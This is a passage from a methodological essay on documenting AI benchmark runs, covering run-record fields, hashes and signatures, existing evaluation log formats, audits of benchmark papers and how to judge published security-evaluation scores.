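  {"path": "tasks.txt", "sha256": "44b6f2d9...", "rows": 40, "public": true},
  {"path": "changes.diff", "sha256": "6ac3e5...", "public": true},
  {"path": "transcripts.jsonl", "sha256": "f1d094...", "rows": 36, "public": false}
],
"null_reasons": {
  "record.supersedes": "not_applicable: first record of this run",
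  "model.endpoint": "withheld: private company gateway",
  "model.weights_commit": "not_reported",
  "model.precision": "not_reported",
  "model.serving_engine": "not_reported",
  "request.temperature": "not_sent",
  "request.top_p": "not_sent",
  "request.top_k": "not_sent",
  "request.seed": "not_applicable: the API has no seed setting",
  "scoring.judge": "not_applicable: exact match"
}
```

| Field | What it holds | Source |
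|---|---|---|
| `harness`, both commits, `uncommitted_edits` | The published code and the code that ran | Software |
| `changes` | Each patch, with its label, reason and timing | Person |
| `post_processing` | Changes to outputs or scores after the run | Software where it logs edits, otherwise person |
| `related_runs` | Smoke tests, discarded runs and repeats | Person |
| `files` | Each file's name, hash, number of rows and whether it is public | Software, except `public` |
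| `null_reasons` | Why each empty field is empty | Both |

### Empty values and automatic checks

The record uses `null` for each missing value and gives a reason. "Not sent" means that the server applied its own default, "not reported" means that the provider does not disclose the value, and "not recorded" means that the evaluator forgot to log it. These cases need separate labels because a reader might find an unsent temperature in the provider's documentation, but nobody can recover a value that the evaluator failed to log.

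A program that fills gaps with plausible values does more harm than one that leaves them empty. The format by Batzner and colleagues has a policy against silent defaults for request settings, but when one of its converters translates an lm-evaluation-harness task that has no numeric score, it enters 0.0 and marks the answer incorrect. An evaluator who converts logs should therefore compare the number of missing scores before and after.

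Before anyone relies on the record, a program can check that:

- every `null` has a reason, and every reason belongs to a `null`;
- the task counts add up, and the score equals solved tasks divided by scored tasks;
- the kind of run follows from the purpose and the counts;
- the hashes match the files, and the transcript file has one row for each started task.

These checks catch careless records but not false ones. The validator that Moghadasi and Ghaderi published with their audit accepts a temperature of 999 because it checks only types and required fields. They deliberately left out plausibility checks so that readers could decide which values are invalid and which are merely odd.

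The harness should save the purpose, settings and task list to the record before the first request, and add the results afterwards. The patches that Moghadasi and Ghaderi offer for two agent programs are about 30 lines each and easy to adopt, but they write everything in a single call at the end of a run, so a power failure like the one in the example would leave no record.

### What existing formats leave out

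Evaluators can reuse parts of at least five existing formats. Judging by their published descriptions, none has a dedicated field for declaring a smoke test or describing a patch, and only Inspect's log records the served model's name separately.

| Format | Smoke test | Patch | Served model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every Eval Ever | No field, though free-form details could hold it | Harness name and version only | One model name, which may be the requested or the served one |
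| Manifest from the twelve-paper audit | No field; subset and size only | Versions and commits only | No field; alias and run date only |
| Sayf-Eval | No field | No field | No field; model name, provider and endpoint only |
| JudgeArena | No field; number of instructions only | Git branch and commit, without uncommitted edits | No field |
| Inspect log | No field for the purpose; task limit only | No description of changes; Git origin and commit of the code, and package versions | Yes, with the output for each task |

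Every Eval Ever (June 2026), the format by Batzner and colleagues, has five blocks: the source of the result, the model, the generation settings, the scores and optional data for each task. It requires seven of its nine top-level fields. The record must include its own creation time, but the time of the run and all the generation settings are optional. A record created today can therefore be valid even if it describes an undated run of an alias from last year.

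Every Eval Ever gives each run a random identifier. Batzner and colleagues rejected using a hash of the settings instead, because no fixed list of settings is sure to identify an evaluation. Random identifiers are also better for security runs. Repeated runs of an agent often give different results, so each needs its own record, but a hash would give runs with the same settings the same identifier. With random identifiers, however, someone can submit one run twice under two identifiers. The validator warns about likely duplicates but accepts them, so analysts have to remove them.

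The manifest from the May 2026 audit by Moghadasi and Ghaderi covers agents better. It has fields for the benchmark's version and commit, the subset and its size, the grader version, the image digest, the run date, the cost, and failure counts in six categories, but not for the number of tasks started or finished. For the example run, an evaluator might enter a full set of 40 tasks and a score of 0.60, which suggests 24 solved tasks instead of the actual 18. Subtracting the 12 unsolved tasks and 6 infrastructure failures in the failure counts from 40 would suggest 22. A careful reader would notice that these figures disagree but could not tell why.

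Sayf-Eval is the standardised harness that Berriche and colleagues released after their audit of cybersecurity benchmarks. Its record includes the scoring rules, such as the denominator policy, written as full sentences. But the sample record in the paper has no field for the state of the provider's content filters, which matters a great deal in a security test. The team had turned off filtering for both commercial models, and a reader has to find this in the paper's appendix.

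JudgeArena, Lushtaku and colleagues' software for tests with judge models, keeps the most detailed record of how a program ran. It saves the exact command, hashes of the judge's prompts, and resolved defaults, which are the values the program used for options the user left unset. Saving these values keeps old records unambiguous if the defaults later change.

The counts in JudgeArena's sample record are enough to work out how the win rate was calculated. The run compared two models on 30 instructions, with 3 wins, 23 losses, 2 ties and 2 missing results, and a win rate of 0.143. This matches (3 + 1)/28, so the program must have counted each tie as half a win and left the missing results out of the total. Including them would have given a rate of 0.133.

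But the counts don't show why the run was done. The AlpacaEval benchmark has 805 instructions, so a run of 30 could be a smoke test or a small subset. The branch name, "feat/versioned-metadata", suggests that someone was trying out the new metadata feature. A one-word entry in a purpose field would have made this clear.

Inspect's log is the most useful source for the model's identity. Batzner and colleagues' converter starts with the name of the requested model and, where the log allows it, replaces it with the name returned with the outputs. In their example, "openai/azure/gpt-4o-mini" becomes "openai/gpt-4o-mini-2024-07-18". The new name identifies the version, but someone who sees only the converted record can't tell that the evaluator requested an alias.

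The most practical arrangement is to keep your own full record and export part of it to a shared format, as Sayf-Eval does with Every Eval Ever. Every Eval Ever allows no extra top-level fields, so the run's purpose and patches have to go into its free-form details. People can read them there, but programs can't search them reliably, because one contributor may write "smoke test" where another writes "debug run".

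### Accepting or refusing partial records

A database that required every minimal field for reproducing a result would reject most published results. *Evaluation Cards*, which draws on the database by Batzner and colleagues, reports that 96.5% of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric lack at least one such field. Batzner and colleagues find that only 23% of results include the temperature and 27% include the service or platform that ran the model, averaged equally across the 31 reporting formats in their database.

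Partial records can still be useful. LLaMA 65B, for example, has two conflicting published scores on MMLU. If someone submitted a third without naming the harness, Every Eval Ever would accept the record with a warning, and an analyst who needs to know the harness could filter it out. Effort is another reason to accept partial records. *Evaluation Cards* points out that checklists and forms duplicate work that evaluators have already done for other reports, and that few people have adopted them in the past.

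The main argument for refusing partial records is that accepting them removes a reason to report every setting. A developer who leaves out an awkward setting gets the same place in the database as one who reports it. *Evaluation Cards* compared results reported by both a developer and an outside party, and found that developers had filled in 0.0% of the reproducibility fields and outside parties 16.6%. A missing field can also become a false value if another program later reads the file and supplies a default. Khare would rather have no report than one that hides such a gap, and his catalogue stops if a source lacks a required entry. This rule is easier for him to apply than it would be for a public database, because he maintains all nine of the catalogue's entries himself.

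I think how strict the requirements should be depends on who writes the record. A collection of other people's results has to accept partial records, because the collector can't recover details that were left out. An evaluator recording a new run has the settings at hand and can reasonably be held to a strict standard. The example record requires every field to be present but allows any of them to be `null` with a reason. If a validator required a number for the temperature, an evaluator who didn't know it would be tempted to enter 0.

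An evaluator could abuse this rule by writing "not recorded" in every difficult field. The file would pass the checks, but readers would see how little the evaluator had kept. Software can also remove much of the temptation by filling in fields automatically. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found omissions but no false statements in the twelve papers they audited, and they conclude that automatic logging would improve disclosure more than stricter peer review would.

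### What a hash proves

A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. Changing even one character produces a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files that produce the same string. If a reader saved the transcripts' hash in September and the file still matches it in December, the file hasn't changed.

Checking the run record against its hash works only if the reader got the hash from somewhere the evaluator can't alter. Otherwise, the evaluator could replace the file and the hash together. Depositing the hash with an outside archive prevents this and also shows that the file existed by the deposit date.

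A hash proves nothing about what happened before someone computed it. Khare notes that a hash can't establish who created a file, when, or whether the collecting program observed everything that mattered. The evaluator in the example could have edited the transcripts before hashing them, or run the benchmark five times and hashed only the best run, and the record would still pass every check.

A hash can also only verify the data that goes into it. Lushtaku and colleagues hash the numbers of the selected instructions, sorted so that their order makes no difference. Matching hashes confirm that two runs used the same numbers, but if these are row numbers, they can refer to different tasks in two copies of the dataset. Batzner and colleagues found a similar problem when they repeated published evaluations. On the Entity-Matching benchmark, their run and the official one followed the same recipe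 but had no examples in common, because the software that prepared the data had changed the row order. They noticed the mismatch by comparing hashes of the examples' content. `tasks.txt` in the example should therefore list each task's identifier and a hash of its content.

### Signatures, attestations and corrections

A digital signature adds the signer's identity. The evaluator signs the record's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone with the private key approved exactly these bytes. It makes the evaluator answerable for the record, but a dishonest evaluator can still sign a false one. Khare advises calling a record "signed" only if it has a signature that someone has verified, because a list of hashes can look equally official.

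An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was produced, ideally from someone other than the evaluator. An outside observer could attest that the run started at the recorded commit. If the model provider signed each response along with the model's name, the evaluator could not invent responses. The evaluator could still leave out an entire run, so the value of an attestation depends on how much the signer could see.

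To make omitted runs easier to detect, an evaluator can keep a log in which each entry contains the hash of the one before:

hᵢ = H(rᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here rᵢ is record number i, H is the hash function and hᵢ is the new hash. Changing or deleting an old record changes every later hash, so an outsider who has kept the latest hash can detect the change. The log is most useful if the evaluator adds the plan before each run. If a plan has no result, readers can then ask about the missing run, but they can't detect runs that were never logged.

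In an append-only log, evaluators correct a mistake by adding a new record. Batzner and colleagues propose three procedures for their database, though they had not yet needed them when they wrote the paper:

- For a minor error, the contributor adds a corrected record, and the two records refer to each other.
- For a faulty result, the maintainers mark the record as retracted, give a reason and keep it in the database.
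- For a dispute that the metadata can't settle, they mark the record as disputed and link to the discussion.

The first procedure adds a `superseded_by` field to the old record, which changes the file so that it no longer matches its published hash. The example record avoids this by linking only to earlier records. If the evaluator later finishes the ten missing tasks, the new record will have the old identifier in its `supersedes` field, and the old file will stay the same. A database can separately index the links from old records to new ones.

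### Releasing a record without its secrets

Some parts of a security run have to stay private. Published access keys would let strangers use the evaluator's account, and a private endpoint's published address could attract attacks. Transcripts may contain working exploits for unpatched flaws. Unreleased tasks would lose their value if models could train on them.

Secrets can enter a record by accident. JudgeArena saves the exact command that started a run, and Sayf-Eval can take an access key in its command. A harness that did both would save any key passed this way in the run record. Khare also keeps home-directory paths, device serial numbers, account details and the provider's request identifiers out of public records. The request identifiers are worth keeping in the private copy, because the provider may be able to use them to confirm that a request took place.

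The safest method is to keep the full record private and generate a public copy from a list of permitted fields and files. Khare's catalogue has such a list for each source and also scans for anything that looks like a credential. The scan alone would miss any kind of secret that its author didn't think of.

The run record should mark withheld values instead of omitting them. In the example, the endpoint is `null` with the reason "withheld". The transcript file isn't public, but the record lists it with its hash and number of rows. Readers therefore know that the file exists, and if the evaluator later shows it to a reviewer, the reviewer can use the hash to confirm that it is the original.

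However, hashes of short or predictable content can reveal that content. For each task, Every Eval Ever stores a hash of the question and the reference answer joined together. Someone who has obtained a private multiple-choice question can hash it with each of the four answer letters and see which result matches. A secret selection of tasks can be guessed the same way. There are about 850 million ways to choose 10 tasks from 40, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes. Adding a long random string, called a salt, before hashing prevents this, as long as the salt stays private until the content can be released.

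Sayf-Eval's export to Every Eval Ever includes the scores and the pipeline settings but leaves out all question-level content. Berriche and colleagues explain that detailed accounts of a benchmark's weaknesses could help people tune models to it. The omission does little to hinder checking in their case, because all eight benchmarks are at least partly public and the team's repository contains the raw responses. If an evaluator's tasks were unreleased, readers of a similar export would have no such second source and could not check the total.

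Publishing a mark for each task under a random label is a good compromise. In the example, readers could then count the 18 successes, 12 failures and 10 missing tasks without learning what the tasks were. Every Eval Ever makes this awkward because its per-task results file requires each task's input, so the evaluator would have to enter a placeholder. A reviewer with access to the private files could also check a sample of the marks against the transcripts.

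## How to judge a published score by its record

People usually want to compare a benchmark score with another score, repeat the run, or draw a conclusion about the model. A gap in the record can rule out one of these uses but not the others. The questions below follow the order of the run record, with the evaluator's identity last because it affects how much to trust the other answers.

| Question | What to look for | What a missing answer blocks |
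|---|---|---|
| Which run produced the score? | Date, purpose and related runs | Any claim about the model, since the score may come from a smoke test or be the best of five runs |
| Which model served it? | Model name in the responses, endpoint and filter state | Repetition, and any claim about a particular version |
| What did the evaluator ask? | Prompt, request settings, attempts, tools and limits | Repetition, and comparison with scores from other setups |
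| What did the scorer read? | Scored field, success rule, metric and direction | All three uses, because the number has no definite meaning |
| How many tasks? | Selected, finished and scored tasks, and the task list | Comparison and claims, because nobody can calculate the sampling error; without the list, repetition too |
| What did the evaluator change? | Patches and post-processing | Repetition, and comparison with scores from the published version |
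| Who ran it? | The evaluator, its ties to the developer and its access to the model | None of the three directly, but readers can't judge how far to trust the other answers |

A benchmark's name is often not enough to identify what a score measures. *Evaluation Cards* gives the example "GPT-5 achieves 0.994 on MATH". MATH is a family of tests, and this score is the accuracy on the "advanced-math" part of one of them, MATH-500, as reported by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. "A CTI-Bench score" is just as vague, because it could come from any of five sets of questions, one of which is scored by average error.

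When a score's record is missing settings, it is safer to rely on what a model or an attack achieved than on what it failed to achieve. A model that captures a flag by a genuine attack can solve that task under at least one setup, even if nobody recorded the prompt. If it fails, the cause may be a short token limit or a broken tool. On a resistance benchmark, a successful jailbreak demonstrates a weakness, but a low attack success rate may only mean that the attacks were poor.

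### Three sentences about the 40-task run

The example record describes a fictional run in which an agent solved 18 of 30 finished tasks in a 40-task benchmark. Someone could report this result in at least three ways.

**"Model M scores 60% on the benchmark."** The 60% leaves out ten tasks, and the present tense turns one run into a general claim. The record supports this instead:

> In an interrupted run in September 2026, model M finished 30 of the 40 tasks in Example CTF 2.1 and solved 18 of them. If it had finished every task, its score would have been between 45% and 70%.

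**"18 of 30 finished tasks, run interrupted."** This is accurate, and it would do as a label in a table whose heading gives the rest of the setup. On its own, it leaves out the model version, the agent software and what happened to the other ten tasks:

> Using example-agent, with up to 100 steps and 60 minutes per task, model-m-2026-09-03 solved 18 of 30 finished tasks in Example CTF 2.1. Infrastructure failures ended six other tasks, and four never started.

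The patch also matters when comparing this result with published scores. The evaluator raised the time limit for starting a container from 30 to 120 seconds, so an agent on the unpatched harness might have lost tasks that this agent could attempt.

**"Model M solves most capture-the-flag tasks."** The record doesn't support this even for the 40 tasks, because the lower bound is 45%. The agent would have had to solve three of the ten missing tasks to reach 21 out of 40. Even then, "most capture-the-flag tasks" would include thousands of puzzles that the benchmark's creators never sampled. A supported version is:

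> Model M solved 18 capture-the-flag tasks, which is at least 45% of Example CTF 2.1.

Adding "preliminary results suggest" to the original sentence would not fix it, because the problem is the scope of the claim, which a hedge does not change.

### A score from the UK AI Security Institute

The same questions apply to real results. In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had completed the 32-step attack on AISI's simulated network in 3 of 10 attempts. The table shows which details that sentence includes and which ones a reader should look up before using the number.

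| Question | In the sentence | To look up |
|---|---|---|
| Which run? | Ten attempts, reported in April 2026 | Dates of the attempts, and any discarded ones |
| Which model? | A name that covers at least two checkpoints | The checkpoint and the state of its filters |
| What did AISI ask? | The goal of the attack | Agent software, tools, and limits on time and tokens |
| What did the scorer read? | Completion of all 32 steps | How the range detects completion, and how far the other seven attempts got |
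| How many tasks? | One task with ten attempts | Whether AISI fixed the number of attempts in advance |
| What did AISI change? | Nothing | The version of the range, and any changes before the May test |
| Who ran it? | A government institute, not the developer | The type of access, and whether the developer reviewed the report |

The entry for the number of tasks is the easiest to misread. Ten attempts at one simulated network measure a single task repeatedly, so the 95% interval of 7% to 65% describes only how often this checkpoint would complete this attack under the same settings. More attempts would narrow the interval, but AISI would need to test the model on other networks to find out whether it can attack them.

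How much of the record a reader needs depends on the claim. One genuine completion is enough to show that the model *can* complete the attack, whatever the prompt was. A claim that it succeeds about 30% of the time applies only to a particular checkpoint, agent and set of limits. No success rate on one simulated network can show that the model could break into most company networks.

A safe way to state the result is "One checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of AISI's simulated network attack in three of ten attempts, according to an April 2026 report."

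### What twelve benchmark papers disclose

In their May 2026 audit, Moghadasi and Ghaderi asked whether a reader with only a benchmark's paper and public repository could work out what its creators had run. They planned to include 15 papers but included 12, eight on agent benchmarks and four on older tests with fixed questions. One auditor scored each paper 0 (absent), 0.5 (partial) or 1 (disclosed) in up to five fields and averaged the scores. A perfect score would mean that a competent reader could attempt a faithful rerun, even if the experiment was badly designed.

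| Field | Agent benchmarks (8) | Classical benchmarks (4) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, subset and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness | 0.44 | Not applicable |
| Inference settings | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Breakdown of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Mean score | 0.38 | 0.66 |

AgentBench scored highest among the agent papers, at 0.70, and SWE-bench and GAIA scored lowest, at 0.20 each. No agent paper earned full credit for its harness, mainly because none gave an image digest.

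The harness field, which the classical papers don't have, raises the agent papers' mean from 0.36 to 0.38, because its own mean is 0.44. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that it lowers the mean, but this contradicts their own figures. The gap between the two groups comes from cost, benchmark identity and the breakdown of failures.

None of the eight agent papers reports the cost of running the models. Two methods can reach the same accuracy even if one answers once and the other makes a thousand attempts and uses a separate checker to pick the best. The cost affects what a security score means as well as the evaluator's budget, because many more people can afford an attack that costs a few dollars than one that costs thousands.

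The scores depend on one auditor's judgement, and the auditor applied the rules unevenly. The SWE-bench and AgentBench papers both report greedy decoding and one attempt per task, and both omit the serving engine for the open models, but SWE-bench got 0.5 for its inference settings and AgentBench got 1. MBPP, a set of programming problems, got full credit for cost because its paper reports the computing used in training, while SWE-bench also reported training compute and got 0. The article also states that all eight agent papers got 0.5 for benchmark identity, but its table gives AgentBench 1. If AgentBench had 0.5 for identity and MBPP had 0 for cost, the two means would be 0.36 and 0.59, so the gap would shrink but not disappear.

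A larger limitation is that all 12 papers introduce a benchmark and none is about security. A system card published this year might disclose more or less than the SWE-bench paper, which came out before most of today's agent software. For two papers, the auditor had only the abstract and the repository's README. Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the audit a pilot and estimate that a representative one would need 50 to 100 papers and a second auditor. The closest evidence for security is the Qatar team's finding that 44 of 72 settings could not be reproduced from documentation alone.

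### Gaps across 100,000 public scores

*Evaluation Cards* has much wider coverage, with 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and 101,843 results (101,955 in the main text). Of its combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 95.6% lack the maximum number of output tokens and 93.9% lack the temperature. Those for agent benchmarks all lack the evaluation plan and the limits on the agent. The median benchmark has 10.7% of its documentation fields filled in.

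These figures describe a database that draws partly on copies of leaderboards. Some of the missing settings may be in an original report that nobody has linked to the score. But a reader who finds the score on the leaderboard still won't see those settings, and usually won't be able to tell what the evaluator asked.

For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party has reported a score. In 181 groups, more than one organisation reported the same metric, and in 94 of these (51.9%) the scores differed by more than 5%. Across all pairs with more than one reporting party, the share with such a difference was only 7.2%, so the rate of disagreement depends heavily on which results one counts.

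The 5% threshold also ignores sampling error. If a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 40 tasks, two runs with the same setup will differ by more than 5 points over half the time. On a small security benchmark, chance alone may therefore trigger a flag for disagreement.

Leaderboards could close some of the gaps themselves. Moghadasi and Ghaderi propose that leaderboards accept a run record with each score and show which fields it fills. Leaderboards could also group scores that share a benchmark and harness, so that readers see which are comparable. They could do all this without rerunning a model or waiting for the developers to agree on a standard.

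### What official guidance asks for

The main US guidance is *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). NIST took comments on the January draft until March 31, 2026, and the document was still a draft in June. Searching by title is the more reliable way to find a final version, because the number may change. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a November draft on another subject ("SI" means super intelligence), is numbered SP 2400-801.

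The NIST draft is voluntary and has three parts: choosing objectives and benchmarks, running the evaluation, and reporting the results. The part on reporting is the most useful for judging a score. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), it asks evaluators to quantify uncertainty, share details and data, and qualify their claims. Evaluators should consider publishing the result of each test item beside the total, and the draft lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. It also warns that prompt format and the task environment can shift results in ways that the statistical analysis doesn't cover, so readers need a record of the prompt even when the uncertainty interval is narrow.

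The July 2026 best-practice guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science builds on the NIST draft and is written for third-party evaluators. It calls for much of the run record. It also recommends that evaluators keep both the judge's and the model's logs, state whether safeguards were on, and note which settings they tried and discarded.

The guide does not cover how to interpret results. It also leaves agent evaluations, whose scores are the hardest to judge, to other documents, including the NIST draft.

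The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that evaluators tune prompts and settings on one part of the tasks and report results only on another, typically 20% to 30% of the total. This is hard to do on a small security benchmark. A 40-task benchmark would have only 8 to 12 tasks for reporting, and a model that solved six of ten would have a 95% interval from about 31% to 83%. The Network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks matters more. An evaluator with few tasks could tune on a different benchmark or use the published settings without tuning. The record should name any tasks used for tuning, because a score on those same tasks will probably be too high.

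Researchers at Princeton University want NIST to add reliability to the draft. They tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs and found that reliability had improved much less than accuracy in models released between early 2024 and late 2025. They divide reliability into four parts:

- consistency, or whether the agent behaves the same way each time;
- robustness to reworded instructions and technical faults;
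- predictability, or whether the agent can tell when it is likely to fail;
- safety, or how much harm its failures cause.

One study ran each task five times and advises against treating a single run as proof of reliable capability. It describes its findings as preliminary because it used few benchmarks, but the argument applies well to security. An agent that finds a working exploit in three out of five attempts is nearly as useful as one that always finds it, if the attacker can keep trying. A company that uses the same agent to check each software update once would miss two problems in five. The average score is 60% for both uses, so a reader needs to know the result of each attempt and which use the claim is about.

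Canada's government is also working on disclosure. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?* proposes principles that go beyond automated tests and are meant to be consistent with both documents. (ISED is the country's department for innovation and industry.)

### Objections to fuller disclosure

Moghadasi and Ghaderi answer the objection that disclosure costs too much by noting that a harness can write the record automatically, so each record costs almost nothing after setup. The team also no longer has to reconstruct the settings behind last month's result. Their argument is convincing for settings, versions and task counts, but less so for the other things that guidance asks for. Five attempts at each task cost about five times as much as one, and people have to check judges' verdicts and remove secrets from transcripts. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement,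 Evaluation and Science acknowledges that evaluators with small budgets will have to set priorities, but does not say which items should come first.

Running a full agent benchmark can cost thousands of dollars per model, which is a good reason to test only a subset. But cost doesn't justify omitting details of a test that has already been run, since reporting "50 of 369 tasks" adds no expense.

Another worry is that disclosure helps developers game the test. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues that models overfit to widely distributed tests. His company built DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions, and keeps the data private. Scale therefore has an interest in this argument, but NIST is taking a similar approach. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, a programme announced in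 July 2026 tests models on data that developers can't see, starting with quantum science, genomics and public safety.

This is a good argument for keeping tasks and answers secret, but it hardly applies to the rest of the record. A developer can't train on the number of finished tasks, the commit hash or the denominator policy. Publishing the extraction rule lets developers teach a model the expected format, but this mostly removes failures that had nothing to do with security. Prompts and attacks are harder to publish safely, since a developer could block the exact jailbreaks in a published set and leave close variants open. Evaluators can withhold the prompts and attacks and publish a hash of them instead.

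When a model runs on its developer's servers, every test question is sent to the developer. A private benchmark then stays private only if the developer doesn't keep the requests or train on them, so the run's record should include the developer's terms for storing data.

The most serious objection is that a bad or false result can have a full record. Moghadasi and Ghaderi accept this and call disclosure necessary but not sufficient for trust. A paper could score 1 in every field even if it used the wrong benchmark, a poor baseline or a model that had seen the answers. If a leaderboard scored completeness, readers would be more likely to mistake a full record for a good test.

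A record makes errors easier to find. If someone doubts the 18 solved tasks in the example run, they can ask for the transcripts, compare the hash and look at how the agent got each flag. If only the 60% score were published, they would not know which run to ask about. The best check against an invented result is for someone else to repeat the run, which requires the settings.

### Developer-run and independent results

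A developer knows its own model best. It can choose suitable settings, use versions without filters and spend more on a test than most outsiders. It also benefits from a good score on a skill benchmark and from a low attack success rate. Outside evaluators have less reason to favour one model and often run several through the same harness, but a provider's bug or an unsuitable prompt can make a good model look weak.

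In the *Evaluation Cards* data, outside evaluators document their runs better than developers do, though that comparison covers only 180 model-benchmark pairs. Developer-only reporting is most common for agent benchmarks (15.1%) and general benchmarks (12.5%), and rare for safety benchmarks (0.8%). Capture-the-flag benchmarks are probably more like agent benchmarks than safety ones, so independent checks may be scarcer for attack skills than for resistance to jailbreaks.

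EvalEval's *All guides*, the advice for developers on the Evaluation Cards website, describes a category with only self-reported results as "impressive, but uncorroborated". That is a sensible default for readers, who should look for a second result without assuming that the developer's number is wrong.

A claim that the evaluator was independent also needs checking. An outside laboratory may depend on the developer for money or early access, and the developer may have the right to read the report before publication. *Audit Cards* (2025) found that most evaluation reports leave out the auditors' backgrounds, conflicts of interest, and level and type of access. The example record's entry, "independent of the developer", would be more useful if it also stated who paid for the run and who approved the report's text.

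Two matching scores can be less independent than they look. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science advises outside evaluators to check early results against the developer's scores or other published ones and to investigate large differences. This is a good way to catch a faulty server, but if an evaluator stops looking for bugs once the scores match, their result depends partly on the published one. If the record gives the score before each correction, a reader can see how much of the agreement came from those corrections.

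When a developer and an outsider report different scores for a model, the average is rarely meaningful. If the outsider allowed one attempt at each task and the developer allowed five, both scores could be correct, but their average would describe neither test. The reader should compare the two records field by field, starting with the model version, filters, attempts and agent software. If either record lacks those fields, someone will have to run the model again under both sets of conditions to explain the difference.
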